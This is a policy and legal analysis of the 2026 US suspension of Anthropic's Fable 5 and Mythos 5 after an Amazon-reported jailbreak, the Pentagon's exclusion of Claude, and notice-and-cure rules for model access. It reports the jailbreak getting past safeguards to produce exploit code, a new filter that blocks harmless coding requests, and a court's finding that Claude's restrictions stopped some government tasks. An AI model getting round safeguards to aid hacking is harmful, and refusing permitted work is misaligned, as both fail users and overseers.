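Anthropic had itself described models of this class as too dangerous for general release, so public access to Fable 5 was acceptable only if the safeguards worked. Amazon got past some of them within days, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials could reasonably worry that a hostile government would find the same method and develop it further.

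They also had reasons to doubt Anthropic's control over access. The government had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

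A more serious suspicion was that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays this from Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

To an export lawyer, the order can look like ordinary caution. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* explains that, on this view, if a jailbreak might give foreigners access to dangerous capabilities, the government should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Stopping the export first matters because an attacker who uses the jailbreak to learn of a flaw in a bank's software still knows about it after Anthropic has blocked the jailbreak.

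Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed almost nothing new. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which security teams do every day. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight could reproduce it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

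Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. Thousands of hours of testing had found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic argued that no provider can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing a model over one would halt new releases across the industry.

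Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence that nobody could have built on it. The government has not published an analysis that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global (2026)).

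The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the improved safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the original safeguards were probably not weak enough to justify a worldwide shutdown, although officials had less information on 12 June.

Anthropic may still have handled the warning badly. A Lawfare article argues that the company brushed officials off. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

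### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, and Kessler said it doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The government has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

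Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

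The order was much broader than the second basis suggests, since it applied to a programmer in Toronto as well as a Chinese spy. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual support for its concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide restriction on that ground unprecedented.

Both bases also require an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

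One of the government's two possible answers is distillation, in which a foreign company copies some of a model's abilities by collecting its outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. Under the export rules, showing a program's object code (the form a computer runs) to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously work back from it to the source code.

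The other answer, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's outputs could themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build a restricted hacking tool. That would support a ban on those outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs, as Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

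The argument that an export took place is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, and weakest for ordinary customers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) did not require a warning before the order, even if the order's legal basis was weak. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including section 558(c), which provides for notice and a chance to comply, and the chapter on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or denied it due process, but those claims are harder to win. If remote access is not an export, a company could also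 argue that the department acted outside the export statute and so cannot rely on the exemption.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks were deadlocked. One difficulty was that officials gave different conditions for lifting the order. Sacks said the government wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Another official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Press accounts described a third demand, for safeguards that nobody could bypass.

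Anthropic could meet the first condition. It had no control over the second, and probably no provider could meet the third.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. The government could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

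Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic in Lutnick's letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to inform it of malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the filter. The company promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

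The detailed terms of the three commitments remain secret. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government by 26 June. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous to sell or safe enough to return. Anthropic's account of the new filter partly answers this but doesn't show whether the filter alone would have been enough.

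Anthropic's position is also less secure than that of a homeowner who has reinstated a loan. The lender can accelerate that loan only after another default, whereas Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". His letter contains no criteria for that decision and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Customers also got back a slightly different product. The new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers who bought Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there separately. Some Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for government approval on 30 June.

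### The letter compared with a mortgage notice

| | Home lender's notice of default | Lutnick's letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | What the borrower has failed to do | No specific details of the security concern |
| Remedy | What the borrower must do to cure the default | Apply for a licence; no reported technical fix |
| Deadline | At least 30 days before acceleration | Immediate effect |
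| Route back | Reinstatement on set conditions, or a court case | A licence, with no published test for granting one or lifting the order |

The letter was clear that disobeying it could lead to civil or criminal penalties, but it was much worse than a mortgage notice in every respect that would have helped Anthropic fix the problem.

Anthropic knew more than was in the letter. Amazon had reported the jailbreak to Anthropic directly, and the company's leaders argued about it with officials by phone that Friday. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. If his account is right, the government identified a fault and a remedy before it acted, and Anthropic turned down the chance to cure the fault.

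According to the Anthropic source, the company received only a demand to take the models down. Ninety minutes would have been enough to switch them off but not to train and test a new filter. A written notice would have shown which request the government made.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick similar questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked when the government had first raised its concern, whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

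### What a 30-day cure period would have risked

A 30-day cure period starting on 12 June would have ended on 12 July. Anthropic and the government resolved the matter in 18 days, so Anthropic would probably have cured the problem in time, and no customer would have lost access.

But Fable 5 would have stayed online with a known jailbreak for much of that time. If the government was right about the danger, this could have been disastrous. The criminal hackers in Anthropic's misuse report took about three hours to take control of one victim's cloud systems. An attacker with a working jailbreak could have spent the 18 days collecting unknown flaws in the software of banks and power companies, then exploited them even after Anthropic had fixed Fable 5.

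The answer therefore depends on how likely the government was to be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs customers $5 million a day, and that a dangerous jailbreak carries a 2% chance each day of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, which averages $20 million a day. If officials think there is an even chance that the jailbreak is that dangerous, leaving the model online has an expected cost of $10 million a day, and they should shut it down. If they think the chance is one in ten, the expected cost falls to $2 million a day, and it makes more sense to investigate while the model keeps running.

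The missing details mattered because Amazon's report could have justified a shutdown if it had revealed abilities that other models lacked. Anthropic told officials by phone on 12 June that other models had the same abilities, but did not persuade them.

The order was also a poor fit for the danger. It restricted foreign nationals, but an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept Fable 5 available to every American.

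A partial restriction might have worked better. Anthropic already sent many cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and could have widened that rule within hours, then narrowed it once the new filter was ready. A hasty block would have annoyed many developers, because Amazon's technique resembled ordinary programming work, but a company that used Fable 5 to summarise contracts could have kept its service. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched for anyone else who had used the jailbreak.

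### Legion LegalTech's suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). The company is in San Jose, California, and makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. Anthropic is not a party to the suit.

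Legion claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argues that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA claim has to overcome the exemption of export controls from APA review, so the argument that remote access is not an export looks more promising.

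If Legion signed Anthropic's standard terms, its contractual right was also limited, because it could use Fable 5 only while Anthropic reasonably believed that providing it was lawful. The Supreme Court's nursing-home decision in *O'Bannon* would also make a due-process claim harder, because the government acted against Anthropic and harmed Legion indirectly. But Legion has a better argument than a customer with only American staff, because the order covered its Canadian programmers.

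Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It said each day of the shutdown disrupted product development and kept its engineers from working normally, according to 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. None of the reports gives a figure for its losses.

Legion's claim of existential harm is hard to accept at face value, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days when it went offline and Legion could still use the Claude models it had relied on before. Legion argues more persuasively that a small company can't easily catch up with competitors that get ahead during a suspension. That would apply mainly to competitors with an equally good model from another provider, since the others had lost Fable 5 too.

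The suit was still pending on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, and no ruling appears to have followed. Legion no longer needs an injunction to regain access, and the government could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again.

### Notice under the voluntary framework

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. A warning at that stage could do far less harm, because no developer yet depends on the model. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June, customers had to wait for the new model but didn't lose any they were already using.

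A government with early access to a model may still not warn the developer of its concerns before launch. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It had also told officials the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Developers therefore can't check whether they would get written reasons, time to fix a problem or a set route back to the market. The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, but Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers don't follow the voluntary path.

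## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude and two rulings on notice

In March 2026, three months before the June order, the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Two federal courts later reached opposite results, partly because they disagreed on whether the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before it decided.

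In this dispute the government was a customer refusing a supplier. It did not cut off any developer's access to a model, and businesses with no military contracts could still buy Claude. The rulings therefore offer little guidance on a developer's right of access. They are useful because the judges had to decide when a government may act first and hear objections afterwards, a question no court has decided for the June order.

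### The dispute over two uses of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI.

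On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation, also on social media. He also forbade companies that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

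Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic did not see the memorandum until after it had sued.

Like a mortgage notice, Hegseth's ultimatum contained a demand, a deadline and a consequence. But it gave Anthropic only three days, and it concerned the contract, not the security risk the Pentagon later relied on. A borrower who pays the sum stated in a mortgage notice cures the default, but Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California judgment, concluded from a government filing that accepting the contract term would not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion, because the Pentagon would still have feared secret changes to the model.

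### Sections 4713 and 3252

The Pentagon used two statutes. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, dates from 2018 and lets federal agencies exclude a supplier whose information technology poses a risk to national security. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the ordinary procedure:

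1. The head of the agency notifies the supplier and gives it an opportunity to respond.
2. The agency head finds in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
3. The same document specifies what the agency may do, such as refusing direct contracts or barring contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency.
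4. The agency can then exclude the supplier.

The agency head may temporarily delay the notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency must then give the supplier notice and an opportunity to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem. The supplier has 60 days from notification to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the exclusion. It can argue that the agency is wrong, but it has no right to remain a supplier if it fixes the problem.

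Section 3252 of title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, does not require the Pentagon to warn the supplier. Lin thought Congress mainly had in mind foreign adversaries, who generally have no right to due process. The safeguards are inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials, make the same written finding about less intrusive measures, and tell congressional committees which ones the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

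| | Section 4713 | Section 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
| What the government fears | Sabotage, malicious functions, theft of data or other manipulation | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion |
| Notice to the supplier | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent | Not required by the statute |
| Court that reviewed the Pentagon's decision | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in California |
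| Result | Exclusion upheld on 25 September | Designation set aside on 27 August |

### The California judgment

Lin held that the Pentagon had violated due process even though section 3252 does not mention notice to the supplier, because an agency that follows a statute must still obey the Constitution.

She first had to identify what the government had taken from Anthropic. The Pentagon was free to choose another AI company, but the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to be considered for government contracts like any other company. Courts require due process when the government does both. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and forbid shops to sell them alcohol. Most developers could not have used this argument against the June order, because the government did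 not label them a danger.

Lin then applied the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and found a serious risk of error. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic would shut Claude down during an operation, which it had no way to do. Anthropic can switch off a model it hosts, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but it can't access, alter or stop a copy installed on the Pentagon's systems. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on the claim. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic the memorandum in advance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake before the designation.

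The Pentagon's remaining worry was that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes. Lin did not consider this urgent, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. It could have declined new versions while it considered Anthropic's reply.

Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before giving notice. If the government warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing its money, for instance, the group could move the money. Without such an emergency, she required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer at least in writing before the designation. She took this rule partly from the D.C. Circuit's own decisions on foreign terrorist organisations and on Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

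Lin also rejected Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available. Neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any such measures. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, with help that Anthropic had repeatedly offered. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence under secretary. The government called its procedural errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

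She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her order removed the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*).

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The majority reasoned that the need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic after the exclusion.

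According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on an AI news site, Anthropic received the notice on 4 March and the supporting materials on 19 March. It responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June, 91 days after the notice. James Mallen, the suspended bank president, could have waited about as long for a decision, but a grand jury had indicted him before he was suspended. Hegseth was reviewing his own decision, which he had publicly called "final" before Anthropic received any formal notice.

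Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had broken section 4713 by delaying notice without a good reason. In April, the same three judges had called the meaning of "urgent" a novel and difficult question when they refused to suspend the exclusion during the case (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). The September majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

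The reasoning gives agencies little incentive to send notice on time, even if another hearing on the same arguments might have been pointless. An agency could exclude a supplier first, invite a reply, reject it and then use the rejection to show that earlier notice would have changed nothing. Officials who have already defended a decision in public are also less likely to reverse it.

The majority was similarly lenient in applying the requirement on less intrusive measures. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude. A total ban is nearly always quicker to design than a partial one, so on this reasoning the requirement would seldom restrain an agency that wants to act quickly.

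The Pentagon had a stronger case on the risk itself. Anthropic trains restrictions into every version of Claude, and the court noted that these had stopped the model from performing some tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Anthropic could not switch off an installed copy, but the majority did not consider this decisive because the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions. The majority held that section 4713 covers a supplier that manipulates how its product works, whatever the supplier's motive.

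Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, so on her reading the Pentagon could not have used section 4713 against it even with perfect notice. Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

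### The six-month phase-out

The government gave itself much more time than it gave Anthropic. In his post, Trump allowed six months for agencies that already used Claude, such as the Pentagon. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that would have ended on 1 September. The 180 days were more than twice the notice OpenAI gave Cursor.

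A long phase-out makes sense for a customer that depends on a model, but this one is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim of urgency. If the Pentagon could safely use Claude for up to 180 more days, it could probably have spent the first 30 considering Anthropic's reply. The Pentagon could answer that contractors would have built Claude into more systems in the meantime, making it harder to remove. A temporary freeze on new uses would have prevented that, and both statutes require officials to consider less intrusive measures of this kind.

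Several civilian agencies acted before the six months were up. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and told employees to work out what depended on it.

Companies that had built Claude into products for the government had no part in the argument over autonomous weapons, and their position was closer to that of a developer that loses access. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer their government products.

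In late March, Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders, but the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force. As a result, from April defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other work, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication.

### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings differ in large part because they applied different statutes. A company that openly insists on contract terms is hard to describe as an "adversary" planning sabotage, but it may be a "person" who manipulates how a product works. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

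The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin's case included Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which applied well beyond military systems and came with no offer of a hearing for Anthropic at any stage. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled on the section 4713 exclusion, Anthropic had received the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it and received an answer.

The disagreement about due process is more direct, because the Constitution applies under both statutes. The Pentagon sent both designations at the same time and relied largely on Michael's memorandum for each. Lin found no emergency that justified acting without a prior hearing, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon needed to move quickly. They also disagreed about motive. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

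Lin's view of the urgency is more convincing. Besides the phase-out, she pointed to an email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, the day the notice arrived, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The majority had good grounds to think the Pentagon shouldn't have to rely on a model that might refuse its requests. That is a reason to change suppliers, which Lin's order allows, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not have replied first.

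On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It complained that Hegseth had justified skipping notice in "a single conclusory sentence" and that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

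The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

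In California, the government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal against Lin's judgment. An appeal would not by itself suspend her order. She had already refused to delay the order by even a week, because the government had obeyed her temporary order for five months without identifying any harm from it.

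## What carries over from mortgages to model access

At least one other party besides the Pentagon acted before hearing the other side. The time allowed for a response varied widely across the disputes, often for reasons unrelated to how serious the default was. The table compares these disputes with a home mortgage, a California franchise and the drug agency's emergency power.

| Case | Default alleged | Curable? | Notice | Harm during notice | Who decides | Route back |
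|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home mortgage | Missed payments | Yes, with money | At least 30 days | Interest and costs, usually covered by the house | Lender, subject to the courts | Right to reinstate |
| California franchise | Breach of the franchise contract | Usually | 60 days, less for some breaches | Unpaid fees or damage to the brand | Franchisor, subject to the courts | Cure keeps the franchise |
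| Drug registration | Poor control of dangerous drugs | Partly | None in an emergency | Addiction and deaths | Drug Enforcement Administration | Hearing, settlement or court |
| Parler | Violent posts | Partly, with better moderation | About a day | More violent posts | AWS | None; the court refused to restore service |
| Windsurf | None; reported sale to a rival | No | Under a week | Supplying a likely competitor | Anthropic | Partial return after six weeks, at Anthropic's choice |
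| OpenAI | Using Claude to help build a rival model | Partly | None reported | More lessons for GPT-5 | Anthropic | Unclear, beyond possible safety testing |
| Cursor | None by Cursor; new owner | Not by Cursor | 76 days, later extended | Possible copying of model outputs | OpenAI | Negotiated agreement |
| Hacking accounts | Breaking into computers | No, once data is stolen | None | Theft within hours | Provider | Appeal to the same provider |
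| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak | Yes, with a new filter | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Possible discovery of software flaws | Commerce Department | Negotiation without published criteria |
| Pentagon exclusion | Feared sabotage, after a contract dispute | Disputed | None before the decision | Apparently little | Defense secretary | Courts, with split results |

Only the borrower and the franchisee have a right to stay once they fix the default. The others needed the decision-maker's agreement or a court's help. Cursor got more than ten times as much notice as Windsurf, mainly because Cursor's contract provided for it.

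### What a developer can lose

A borrower can lose a house and the equity in it, while a developer owns no part of the model. The comparison still holds on this point because cure periods protect more than ownership. They also protect what someone has built around a thing that another party can take away. A borrower with no equity has the same right to cure as one with equity, and franchise laws protect franchisees, who own no part of the brand.

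Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, dealt with this kind of dependence. A maker of surgical staplers cut off its US distributor a day after their contract renewed. The distributor had at least $10 million of unsold staplers, which dealers might have hesitated to buy during a legal dispute. The trial judge restored the distributorship until the case was decided. Posner considered the distributor's loss irreparable mainly because the maker was insolvent and might never pay damages. A developer whose contract excludes damages for suspension has a similar problem, even if its provider could afford to pay them.

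Most developers can switch models, so only those that can't have a claim close to the homeowner's.

### Whether the developer can repair the breach

A borrower who makes a late mortgage payment and covers the lender's costs puts the lender back where it was. A developer can repair some breaches almost as completely, for example by passing an identity check or replacing a stolen key. But it can't take back what a hacker has stolen or erase what its engineers learned from a rival's model. For these breaches, a cure can only mean that the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to happen again, and someone has to judge whether both are true.

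Such judgements can still have deadlines. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), if a national authority finds that a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, breaks the rules of the EU's AI Act, it must give the operator up to fifteen working days to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it.

California is much stricter about a breach that may be easy to repair. Its AI Transparency Act, in operation since August 2026, requires some models to be able to mark their output as AI-generated. If a licensee changes a model so that it can no longer do this, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. A licensee that removed the marking by accident might restore it in an afternoon, so the 96 hours would make more sense as a deadline for restoring it than for revoking the licence.

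### What protects the other side during the wait

A lender can wait because it has a claim on the house. A provider has no such security, and neither do the people a misused model could harm. A bond or deposit can provide some. In the stapler case, the distributor posted a $5 million bond to cover the maker's losses if the order proved to be a mistake. A developer could pay a deposit, but a small startup might not be able to afford one, and money can't undo some harms, such as the theft of private medical records.

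Unlike a lender, the provider can protect itself by monitoring requests and blocking particular kinds. If the developer's product is an AI agent, the developer can also delay actions that would be hard to reverse. Perez suggests holding a bank transfer before it settles, or keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. A developer could accept limits like these during the cure period in exchange for keeping its access.

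### How quickly harm can happen

Interest on a late mortgage payment builds up over months, but an attacker using a model may need only a few hours to cause harm. Honest mistakes can cause harm just as quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A suspension that required thirty days' notice would come too late to prevent such a loss.

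However, the need for speed only changes the order of the steps. A provider that must suspend a developer immediately can still give its reasons the next day, accept proof of a cure and restore access.

Stopping too little is also a risk. Perez used two AI models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. In 632 incidents, the system could have been stopped but wasn't, and in 506 of those the main thing missing was legal authority. Many of the incidents involved deepfakes and fraud, and Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how one classifies them. The figures therefore provide little evidence about business access to models, but they are a reason to be careful about weakening a provider's power to act first.

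### Customers and possible victims

A foreclosure mainly affects one household and perhaps its neighbours. Suspending a developer's model access can interrupt service for thousands of customers who did nothing wrong, but leaving that access in place can endanger people who have no connection to the developer.

A cure period for the developer does not by itself protect either group, but other rules could help. Chinese rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require the provider to tell users before a service ends. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as assessing emergency patients or authorising payments, during an AI interruption. With such a fallback, a provider could suspend a dangerous product sooner, because the suspension would do less damage.

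### A rule for when to suspend first

A provider that suspects a breach can make two mistakes. It can leave a dangerous developer online, or it can cut off an innocent one. A simple rule compares the average cost of each, using three estimates:

- *p* is the probability that the breach is real and continuing;
- *h* is the harm the breach would do each day if it is real; and
- *c* is the loss that a cut-off would cause each day.

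Immediate suspension makes sense if:

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The left side is the expected harm from a day's delay, and the right side is the expected loss from a day of wrongful suspension. Posner used the same kind of comparison in the stapler case to decide when a court should restore supply before trial. He presented his formula as an aid to judgement, "not offered as a new legal standard", and acknowledged that courts usually can't put numbers on the harms.

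The table applies the rule to three invented cases in which a cut-off would cost $50,000 a day.

| Case | *p* | *h* | Expected harm from waiting a day | Expected wrongful loss from suspending for a day | Suspend if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing paperwork | 0.9 | $100 | $90 | $5,000 | 99.8% |
| Suspected serious attack | 0.2 | $5 million | $1 million | $40,000 | 1% |
| Suspected moderate misuse | 0.2 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 33% |

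The provider should suspend access over the suspected attack even though the developer is probably innocent, and send only a notice about the missing paperwork, where it is almost certain of the breach.

In the moderate case, a full suspension would cost more than waiting, but the provider may do better by blocking one capability. Suppose this would prevent 90% of the harm and cause only 10% of the loss from a full suspension. The expected harm falls to $2,000 a day and the expected wrongful loss to $4,000, for a total of $6,000, compared with $20,000 from doing nothing and $40,000 from a full suspension. If the investigation then strengthens the suspicion, the provider should move to a full suspension only once *p* rises above about 82%.

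The same partial block would leave $100,000 a day of expected harm from the suspected attack, so a full suspension would still be better.

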